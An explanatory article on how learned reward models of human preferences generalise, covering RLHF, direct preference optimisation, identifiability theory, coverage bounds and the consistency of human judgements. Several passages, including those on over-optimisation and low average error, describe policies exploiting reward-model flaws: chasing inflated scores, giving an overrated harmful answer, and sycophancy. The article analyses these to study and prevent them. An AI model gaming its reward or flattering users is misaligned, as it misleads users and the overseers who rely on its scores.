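# How well learned models of human task preferences generalise to new situations

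## What task preferences are and how a model of them is trained

A task preference is what a person wants from how a particular task is done. For example, a reader may prefer the shorter of two summaries of the same article, a programmer may prefer an edit that changes three lines of code to one that rewrites the file, and someone may want a robot arm to set a cup down slowly. People find such preferences easy to act on but hard to write down. Most readers can choose between two summaries, but almost nobody could state a rule that picks the better one every time.

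AI developers collect many choices of this sort, train a model to predict them, and use the predictions in place of a person's judgement when they train an AI system or select its behaviour. This model, called a *reward model*, takes a request and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to choose. The aim is to save human time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing programs and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did. A reward model scored the rest. The method therefore depends on how accurate those scores are where no person gave feedback.

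### Task preferences and human values

Training AI systems on people's choices is often described as teaching the systems human values. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) question that description, writing that such training captures task preferences "often styled as 'human values'". They suggest that safety researchers instead model "timeless human values", meaning the factors that make an act right or wrong, and things good in themselves, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship. One of their reasons is that people prefer smarter models, so training on preferences also raises general ability, a side effect they call a *capabilities externality*.

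The other reason comes from a post in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum. Hendrycks and co-authors say that task preferences, such as "I like this Netflix movie" and "I like this summary more", are less robust and less relevant than wellbeing and impartiality when the world changes a great deal.

That claim combines two ideas, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that people in a transformed world may no longer care how a book summary reads but still care about suffering. The second is that a scoring rule that fits today's choices may mispredict future ones, even if people's preferences stay the same. Hendrycks and co-authors argue from examples and report no experiment on either idea. Experiments can test only the second, which also applies to values, since a model of impartiality also learns from examples and can get unfamiliar cases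 wrong. The post also records an opposing objection, that ethics is too unsettled to hand to a machine and that modelling preferences would be better.

In practice the two are hard to separate. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models on human choices. They say they aligned the models to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their hired labellers and their own researchers, not to any broader notion of human values. Yet the labellers had to weigh truthfulness and possible harm along with usefulness. Their instructions prioritised helpfulness to the user when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A labeller could therefore follow the instructions correctly both times and still choose differently between the same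 two responses. The data record preferences under a given set of instructions, and those instructions shape any model trained on the data.

### From comparisons to a reward model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest full example, because its system had only one task, which was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers started with a language model that had already learned from the summaries people wrote of their own posts. The system whose behaviour is being trained is called the *policy*.

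For each post, the researchers sampled summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the poster's own summary. Labellers saw two summaries at a time and picked the one that would more faithfully convey the post to a reader who had only the summary. Each such choice is called a *comparison*, and the researchers released 64,832 of them.

Other teams collect comparisons differently. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled the comparisons from all the rankings together, the reward model overfitted (it fitted its training data too closely to predict new choices well) after one pass through the data. The team fixed this by keeping all the comparisons from each ranking together as one training item. Christiano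 and colleagues asked people to choose between two video clips, each one to two seconds long. People could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a preference for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the team dropped the pair.

The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Stiennon and colleagues took their summariser and added an output layer that produces a single number. The copy keeps what the language model has learned about text in general, which is one reason to expect sensible scores for responses quite unlike any in the comparisons.

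To get from scores to predicted choices, all three teams rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores out of paired choices. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the chance that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.0, it predicts that people will choose the first response 73% of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same 73%. A difference of 2.0 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how often one beats the other.

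Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write $y_w$ for the response that the person chose, $y_l$ for the other and $x$ for the prompt. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all comparisons. In the case of 2.0 against 1.0, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked the first response and 1.31 if the person picked the second. Each comparison also pushes on the gap between the scores, and the push is as large as the model's surprise: 0.27 towards a wider gap after the expected choice, 0.73 towards a narrower one after the unexpected choice. If many people judge this same pair and 73% of them choose the first response, the pushes balance and the gap settles at 1.0.

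Practitioners add small corrections. The formula doesn't set a zero point for the scores, so Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs until the human-written summaries averaged zero. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes no matter how large the difference in quality is. That assumption lowers the 73% to 71% and caps all predictions at 95%.

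The loss depends only on the comparisons in the dataset, so two reward models can fit those comparisons equally well and still give different scores to a legal brief or a piece of code that no labeller saw.

### Using the scores

*Best-of-N sampling* uses a reward model without spending compute on training the policy. It draws N responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA used this technique to make training data, sampling several replies to each chat prompt from another developer's model, GLM-5, and keeping the reply that a reward model rated highest.

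Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Left alone, it would chase the score wherever the score led, so Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

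$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the same for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalised. If training has made a response 20 times as likely as it was, the response loses 0.3 points when $\beta$ is 0.1, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. Stiennon and colleagues give the penalty two purposes: to keep the policy's outputs varied, and to keep them close to the kind of text that the reward model was trained on. The second purpose amounts to a precaution against poor generalisation, which the method has included from early on.

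Developers can then repeat the process by having labellers compare the new policy's responses and refitting the reward model. In the InstructGPT project, most of the comparisons came from policies that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning, and some came from policies that had.

### Kinds of reward model

A separate model that outputs a number is the classic design. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without one. Their starting point is a mathematical fact about the penalised reward above: the policy that maximises it gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

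$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley-Terry formula both responses share a prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels. A developer can put this expression into the loss in place of $r$ and tune the language model directly on comparisons. The tuned model then contains an *implicit reward model*. A response counts as good to the extent that tuning made it likelier, and the response that became 20 times as likely now earns 0.3 points where before it paid them.

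*Generative* reward models are language models that write a judgement before they score. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA report, receives a conversation and two candidate replies, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the two. NVIDIA trained this kind of judge partly on collections of human comparisons. To explain the switch from Bradley-Terry models, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several earlier papers and states that generative reward models generalise better and so leave the policy fewer flaws to exploit. DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), dropping reward models that output only a number and having the policy act as its own judge. It reports that a small and varied set of human annotations was enough because the model could apply its reasoning to new tasks. Both companies are describing their own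 methods, but benchmarks and controlled tests can check their claims about generalisation.

Some rewards need little or no preference data. For mathematics and programming, a developer can often use a *checkable reward*, where a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. For open-ended work, many developers now write *rubrics*. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for a given prompt, with a reward that is the weighted sum of the scores on each. A rubric for summarising a drug trial might give three points for reporting the main outcome correctly and one for stating the number of patients, so a summary with the correct outcome but no patient count would earn three of four. A language model usually does the marking, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026)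 notes that the method depends strongly on the quality of whatever does the checking. Rubrics still express preferences, because someone decided that the outcome was worth three times the patient count. Whether that weighting suits the next trial is again a question of generalisation.

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots, and taught one robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summaries in 2020. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended it to the wide range of prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted, and their labellers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. By late 2026 preference models are used alongside other rewards. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning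 on checkable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage of training. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the main stage uses checkable rewards, and RLHF comes at the end to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users.

### Five meanings of "new situation"

*Distribution shift* is the difference between the data a reward model is trained on and the data it meets in use. It takes at least five forms, so a claim that a reward model generalises can mean different things. Researchers usually measure success as the share of human choices that the model predicts correctly. This share is called *in-distribution accuracy* on data like the training data and *out-of-distribution accuracy* on data unlike it. High accuracy under one form of shift is only weak evidence of high accuracy under the others, and all five may occur in a single conversation with a public chatbot.

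The mildest form is *new prompts*, requests of a familiar kind that are missing from the training data. Ouyang and colleagues tested for this by splitting their prompts by customer, so that no customer supplied both training and test prompts. Reinforcement learning requires this kind of generalisation from the start. The InstructGPT policy was trained on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model had to score every response.

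*New kinds of task* require more generalisation. Stiennon and colleagues applied their Reddit-trained policy to news articles without training it on news, and it wrote summaries nearly as good as the human-written references, but the task was still English summarisation. InstructGPT generalised to less familiar tasks. Its data were over 96% English and rarely included code, yet it could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. The InstructGPT result is hard to interpret as evidence about the reward model, because the policy may have inherited these skills from GPT-3, its base model, which could already do these things with careful prompting.

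A reward model may also be used for *new people*, whose preferences differ from those of the labellers. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, compared with 72.4% on the labellers in the training set. The drop is small, but the groups differed little, since they all came from one team of about 40 contractors who had passed the same screening test. Users differ more from the labellers than the labellers do from each other, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that a labeller reading a user's prompt can misjudge what the user wanted.

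The responses can change while the prompts and people stay the same. A reward model learns from text that particular policies wrote, with their habits of length and tone and their typical mistakes. *Responses from new systems* have different habits and mistakes. Developers routinely encounter this change. *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, for example, describes using a reward model to rank replies from GLM-5. It cites a 2025 paper for the reward model and a 2026 paper for GLM-5, so the reward model was very probably ranking replies from a system that did not exist when people made the comparisons behind it.

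*Responses produced by optimising against the reward model* are a harder case, because optimisation shifts them towards whatever the model overrates. Suppose a reward model gives confident responses half a point too much. Among ordinary responses the error does little harm, since tone varies for all sorts of reasons and half a point seldom decides the ranking. But training a policy against this reward model will push it towards a confident tone on every prompt, and best-of-N sampling with a large N has much the same effect. With enough optimisation, the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls, which is called *over-optimisation*. Christiano and colleagues encountered a version of this in 2017 and found that they needed to keep collecting comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour during training to stop it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

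## What theory says comparisons can and cannot determine

Many different scoring rules would perfectly fit even unlimited comparisons from people who choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Statisticians call a quantity *partially identifiable* when even unlimited data only narrow it down to a set of candidates. Some differences between the candidates never affect behaviour. Others affect it only in situations that people did not judge, and these limit how far a reward model can generalise.

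### Scores that fit the same comparisons

The simplest ambiguity arises because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt changes no predicted choice, and each prompt can have its own shift. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, therefore describe the best that training can achieve as

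$$\hat r(x, y) \approx r^*(x, y) + c(x),$$

where $r^*$ is the score behind people's choices, $\hat r$ is the learned score and $c(x)$ is an unknown constant for each prompt.

The constant does not affect how a developer ranks responses to a single prompt, as in best-of-N sampling, but it can cause errors when scores are compared with a fixed threshold. For example, a rule might withhold any medical answer scoring below 5. If the learned scores for questions about drug doses are 10 points too high, even the worst answers about doses may pass. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) makes the same point about policies that must reach a minimum level of welfare. Shifting the scores for each prompt changes the welfare level without changing any comparison.

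Comparisons can also leave the scale of the scores undetermined. Some reward models give each response an average score and a spread, and doubling every average and spread leaves all predicted choices the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that absolute judgements remove this ambiguity. If the data also show how likely each response is to exceed each of two fixed quality thresholds, only one average and one spread fit that response.

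According to *ResponseRank* (2025), relative scores are meaningful only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons. If labellers compare poems only with poems and legal briefs only with legal briefs, the data don't determine whether a good poem should outscore a mediocre brief, even though the reward model will still give each a score.

In tasks with many steps, such as moving a robot arm, each step has a reward $R(s, a, s')$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and ending up in situation $s'$. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions produce the same data and which lead to the same behaviour. When several reward functions fit the data, the ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if they all serve that purpose equally well. *On Generalizing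 Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes the same approach to tasks with several objectives.

If people compare stretches of behaviour of every possible length, and choose by total reward with Bradley-Terry noise, then Skalse and colleagues prove that the comparisons fix the reward of every step that can happen. If people compare only complete runs from the start, a further ambiguity appears, known as *potential shaping*:

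$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\Phi$ assigns a number to each situation, the same one for all starting situations, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With no discount, potential shaping is like giving a robot 5 points for picking up a cup and taking them back when it lets go or the run ends, so the additions cancel over a complete run. Potential shaping never changes which policies are best in any environment.

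Human error makes comparisons more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 73% of choices favour one option, that option is worth one point more than the other, and if 88% do, it is worth two points more. People who never made mistakes would reveal only the order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows why the order isn't enough. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of a win and a 10-point loss. The gamble is worth taking if the win pays 11 points, but not if it pays 9. Error-free people would rank the win first, the safe option second and the loss last in both cases, so their comparisons can't reveal whether the gamble is worth taking. Skalse and colleagues point out that the advantage of noisy choices depends heavily on the noise having the assumed form.

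### When the environment changes

Comparisons cannot determine the reward for steps that are impossible in the environment where people judged behaviour. Suppose a simulated robot arm has a cup fixed to its gripper. The cup can never fall, so a reward function that gives a million points for dropping it fits the comparisons as well as one that takes a million away. This makes no difference in the simulation, but on a real arm that can drop the cup, the reward for doing so depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

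A different problem affects data that only reveal how good each action is on average. Suppose moving the arm fast spills the drink 10% of the time. One reward function gives 1 point for a clean move and −9 for a spill, which averages 0. Another gives 0 for both. An expert would behave the same way under either. On an uneven floor, where fast moves spill the drink half the time, the first function averages −4 and the second still averages 0, so only the first gives a reason to slow down.

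Skalse and colleagues study data that can be computed from the long-run value of actions, including demonstrations by a perfect expert. They prove that if an action's consequences differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any chosen average reward, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that average reward in the new environment. The proof assumes that reward can depend on where an action leads. The result does not apply to comparisons based on total reward, because people see a bad outcome itself, such as a spill, and mark it down. This favours learning from comparisons, as long as people actually judge by what happened.

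### What people compare

The usual assumption, which Knox and colleagues attribute to nearly all the work on robots and games as well as to InstructGPT, is that people add up the reward in each of two segments of behaviour and tend to prefer the larger sum. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far each segment falls short of the best available behaviour, which they call its *regret*. Where actions have certain outcomes,

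$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward collected} + V^*(\text{end})\big],$$

where $V^*$ is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a situation.

Suppose a walker loses one point per step and starts five steps from a goal, so that $V^*(\text{start})$ is −5. After two steps towards the goal, the walker has collected −2 and can get at best −3 more, so the regret is 0. After two steps away from it, the walker has also collected −2 but can get at best −7 more, so the regret is 4. The reward-sum account predicts that people are indifferent between these two segments, while the regret account predicts that 98% prefer the walk towards the goal.

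To see which account fits real choices better, the researchers taught online workers a delivery game on a grid and collected 1,812 preferences from the 50 who understood it well enough. They knew the game's true rewards, so they could compute what each account predicted. The average loss was 0.57 under the regret account and 0.62 under the reward-sum account, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret fits better, but both accounts leave much of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

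The choice between the reward-sum and regret accounts affects what a system learns. If every step earns +1 instead of −1, the reward sums of equal-length segments all shift by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same, but the best plan becomes avoiding the goal forever. Something similar happened with the human data. Without segments that ended early, which help determine the constant added to each step's reward, the reward-sum method produced a policy that scored −12.7 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and perfect behaviour scores 1, while the regret method scored 0.999. With those segments included and enough preferences, both methods came close to perfect.

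*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learning method assumes they judge by summed reward. The method then learns how large a mistake each action is and treats this as the action's reward. In the original environment, learning the sizes of the mistakes exactly leaves the best policies unchanged, and in simulations the mislabelled reward even made learning faster. With imperfect estimates, some policies wrongly sought or avoided the end of the task.

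A change of environment can do more harm. Suppose a van has to get from a junction to a depot and loses one point for each step. The bridge takes two steps and the one-way ring road takes five, so turning onto the ring road is a three-point mistake, and no other step is a mistake. A method that treats these judgements as rewards can conclude that the turn loses three points and that driving loses none. On this map, the van still correctly takes the bridge. Then roadworks slow the bridge crossing to ten steps. The van would now lose ten points by the bridge and five by the ring road, but the learned reward still deducts nothing for the bridge and three points for the ring road, so the van takes the slower route over the bridge.

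Switching to the regret account would not by itself prevent the van's failure on the new map. People would make the same choices on the old map if driving carried no penalty and the turn carried a three-point penalty, so comparisons from that map cannot distinguish this possibility from the actual rewards. Knox and colleagues (2022) prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons lead to the right policies, but their proof covers only the environment where people judged. The transfer theorem of Skalse and colleagues also applies, because regret is computed from the long-run value of actions. To transfer the reward to a new map, a method needs some assumption about the reward's form, for example that all steps on the same road surface carry the same penalty.

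In the 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues also tested transfer by using the rewards learned from human preferences on 100 new maps with the same true reward. The reward-sum method fell short of near-perfect performance about twice as often at two of the seven dataset sizes, but the difference was not statistically significant at any size. One likely reason is that the rewards were built from features such as road surfaces and coins, which mean the same thing on every map.

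The dispute has had little practical effect on chatbots so far. Developers have usually trained a chatbot to produce the best-scoring reply to the current message. Knox and colleagues show that this procedure is the same whether the score stands for reward or for the size of a mistake, though the justification differs. If the score is a reward, the procedure ignores how a reply affects the rest of the conversation, and Knox and colleagues find no good reason for that. If the score measures the size of a mistake, it already accounts for later turns, so choosing the best-scoring reply makes sense. The two readings would lead to different training if developers wanted a reward they could add up over a whole conversation.

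People may depart from the assumed account in other ways as well. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who do not look closely at everything they compare:

$$\text{log-odds of choosing } A = \text{attention} \times (\text{worth of } A - \text{worth of } B) + \text{default pull towards } A.$$

A 73% majority for $A$ corresponds to log-odds of 1.0. It could mean that $A$ is worth one point more than the alternative and people paid full attention. It could also mean that $A$ is worth one point less, but people paid half attention and $A$'s greater length gave it a pull of 1.5. The paper proves that for any proposed set of worths, some pattern of pulls reproduces the observed choices exactly. More comparisons or a larger reward model cannot resolve this ambiguity. The developer needs a different kind of information, such as evidence of how much attention people paid.

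The Bradley-Terry model also cannot represent choices that run in a circle. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers in which people choose $b$ over $d$ 98% of the time, $d$ over $c$ 94% and $c$ over $b$ 64%. When either $a$ or $b$ is compared with either $c$ or $d$, the log-odds on average favour $a$ and $b$, yet the best-fitting scores are lower on average for $a$ and $b$. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* notes that when the assumed model of how people choose is wrong, more preference data need not eliminate the error. Disagreement between people is a further difficulty because pairwise choices cannot reveal which types of labeller produced them, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores getting people to choose in the way the method assumes,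 rather than changing the method.

### Low average error can still mean bad behaviour

A policy that maximises a reward model's scores can behave badly even if the assumed account is right and the reward model is very accurate on average. Suppose a chatbot gives ordinary answers, each worth 5 points, 99.9% of the time and a harmful answer, worth 0, the rest of the time. The reward model scores the ordinary answers correctly but gives the harmful one 10, so its average error is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 points. Only about one in 500 randomly drawn pairs of answers sets the harmful answer against an ordinary one, so a test on a few hundred comparisons could easily miss the fault. But a policy that maximises the score gives the harmful answer every time.

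Weaker optimisation produces the harmful answer less often. Best-of-N sampling returns it whenever it is among the N draws, which happens 1% of the time with 10 draws, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model helps only if it is strong. Raising the harmful answer's probability from 0.1% to 100% makes it 1,000 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.1, the penalty is therefore 0.69 points, while the apparent gain is 5 points.

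Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no method of choosing responses can avoid this problem altogether. They measure the reward model's error $\varepsilon^2$ as the average squared error on the starting model's own responses. They also define a coverage number $C$, which is large when the starting model rarely produces the responses that an ideal policy would give. For any method, there is a case in which it falls short of the ideal policy by at least

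$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The example above shows why if we add a second world in which the rare answer really is worth 10 points. The developer sees the same scores and probabilities in both worlds. Always giving the rare answer loses 5 points in the first world, never giving it loses 5 in the second, and tossing a coin to decide loses 2.5 in each. No method can guarantee a loss below 2.5. The formula gives the same figure, since $C$ is 1,000 for an answer that appears once in 1,000 draws and the average squared error is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.

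Some methods come close to this limit. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N sampling can get steadily worse as N grows, and they propose an alternative that penalises large increases in probability more heavily. A response's probability grows exponentially with its score under the usual penalty, but at most in proportion to the score under theirs. In the example, the usual penalty gives the harmful answer a probability of 13% when $\beta$ is 1 and 96% when $\beta$ is 0.5. The heavier penalty reduces these to 0.6% and 1.1%, but it also makes a rare answer that really is excellent gain probability more slowly.

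### When guarantees hold

Positive results usually require that the data cover the responses that matter, that the assumed account of choice is correct, and that optimisation stays within limits. Song and colleagues call coverage *global* if no policy could make any response more than $C$ times as likely as the starting model does. This condition is impractical for long texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{225}$ possible texts of 48 tokens, so $C$ would have to be at least that large. *Local* coverage is a weaker condition that requires the same bound only for policies that stay close to the starting model.

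Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty and bounded scores needs only local coverage to keep its shortfall at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the scores. Song and colleagues prove that direct preference optimisation needs global coverage, because its training does not test what the policy writes outside the dataset. If tuning underrates every response in the data by 0.01 points and $\beta$ is 0.1, about 10% of the policy's probability can fall on responses that nobody has judged. Local coverage has limits too, since a policy can stay close to its starting model by the usual measure and still make some responses enormously more likely.

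More recent theorems relax the coverage condition or show how to meet it. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that a simple method without built-in caution can learn efficiently from a fixed dataset, at a rate that depends on how well the data cover the relevant policies. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) assumes only that the data cover the individual situations and actions in the best policy's runs, not the complete runs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) shows that each round of comparisons on the current policy's responses can improve coverage for the next round. This is a theoretical reason to collect new comparisons during training, which Christiano and colleagues found necessary in 2017.

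Comparisons can sometimes cover responses that nobody has judged. Song and colleagues describe three responses with two features each, at (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a score that is a weighted sum of the features. If people's choices put the second response one point above the third, the first must be one point above the second, even if nobody has judged the first. This prediction relies on the weighted-sum assumption, and it is wrong if the true score levels off or falls as the first feature increases.

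The third condition, limited optimisation, can make some large errors harmless. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy-gradient training, the standard kind of reinforcement learning for language models, in a simplified setting with one prompt. Each response influences training in proportion to its current probability, so an overrated response that the policy almost never produces has little effect at first. The paper proves that wrong scores on sufficiently rare responses barely change the result of a training run of limited length. The responses must be exponentially rarer as the run gets longer, so the guarantee weakens quickly.

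Some scoring errors even help training. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best response was worth 1 point, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the policy started out much more likely to write the mediocre response than the best one. With correct scores, training stalled at the mediocre response. When they wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

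Accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how well a reward model will train a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still improve a policy much more slowly than a less accurate one, if it gives nearly equal scores to the policy's usual responses. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a stand-in for the truth. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement measured by the stand-in stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even when they adjusted accuracy to ignore errors that are harmless according to their theory.

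The negative theorems in this area are worst-case results. They prove that a bad case exists, not that training tends to produce one, and Huang and colleagues say that their bounds may be conservative. No adversary chooses a trained network's errors, which is a reason to expect better results than the worst case. But the errors are systematic, so a network that overrates flattery will overrate it in many responses. An optimiser can find such a fault much more easily than the single harmful answer in the example. If a fault affects 0.1% of responses, 1.6% of best-of-16 draws will include at least one response with it. If it affects 5% of responses, 56% of draws will.

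## How consistent human judgements are, and how learning methods deal with inconsistency

The Bradley-Terry model allows for one kind of human error, in which people sometimes pick the response they like less, especially when the two are close in quality. Real comparisons depart from a single consistent scale in four ways, and only the first resembles this error. A person may judge the same pair differently on another day. Different people may want different things. Choices may be circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A choice may change with the wording of the question or with the other options available. More data will average out random error, but it won't resolve disagreement between people.

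### One person, the same question twice

Few preference datasets include repeated comparisons, so direct measurements of consistency are rare and small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, reports a test in which ten people compared pairs of replies and compared them again three days later. They favoured the same reply both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The rate was 58.6% (17 of 29) when the person had at first found one reply only slightly better, and 74% for the other 46 comparisons.

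Someone who picks their favourite of two options 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Self-agreement of 68% can therefore occur when only 20% of answers, not 32%, go against the person's favourite. A reward model that always predicted the favourite would be right about 80% of this person's choices, and no model could do better. If the person is less consistent on some pairs than on others, but self-agreement is still 68% overall, the best possible accuracy is between 68% and 80%.

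In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched existing data for accidental repeats. In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies, they found 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100.

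The researchers looked more closely at 44 of the inconsistent cases, in which the exchanges were identical. They classed 25 as *non-attitudes*, a term from survey research for answers with no opinion behind them, and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. Because these counts cover only inconsistent cases, they don't show what share of all ratings lacks an opinion behind it.

### People who disagree with each other

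Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, whose judgements were not used for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found similar agreement on long research reports. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time.

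Agreement depends on the subject. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation but 0.35 for reports on the arts. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), agreement on comparisons of research proposals was only 0.24 on a similar scale.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences* treats the 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, and concludes that its model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap to that bound. The arithmetic for repeated judgements also applies here, and gives a ceiling of between 71% and 83% for predicting one expert's choice. It is 71% only if the experts all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, so the model may have much more room to improve than the paper suggests.

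Averages over many people can be very stable even when individuals disagree. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot replies, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The reliability of these estimates was 0.97 or higher, where 1 is perfect. That is good evidence that the averages are reproducible, but it is little guide to how much individuals agree. If 60% of a population prefers A to B, both halves will put A's share near 60%.

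Having people judge the same item twice can separate real differences between them from carelessness. If they agree with themselves no more often than with each other, noise could explain all the disagreement, but if they are much more consistent with themselves, they are applying different standards. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found the second pattern. Its raters gave stable answers when they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, but agreement between them on similarity of meaning was only 0.33. However, they were rating how alike two responses were, not which they preferred.

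Raters can also apply different standards because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Both raters can be perfectly consistent, so asking them the same question again would not reveal the misunderstanding.

### Choices that run in a circle

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was the most intelligent, the second the best looking and the third the richest. Across these three qualities, the first was better than the second on two, the second was better than the third on two, and the third was better than the first on two. Seventeen students made circular choices. All seventeen preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first,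 as they would if they picked whichever partner was better on more qualities.

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky used five gambles to produce circular preferences. The gambles ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00, with the chance of winning rising slightly as the prize fell. A wheel with a shaded sector showed the odds. People tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because the shaded areas looked alike, but the better chance when comparing the two extremes, because the difference in odds was obvious.

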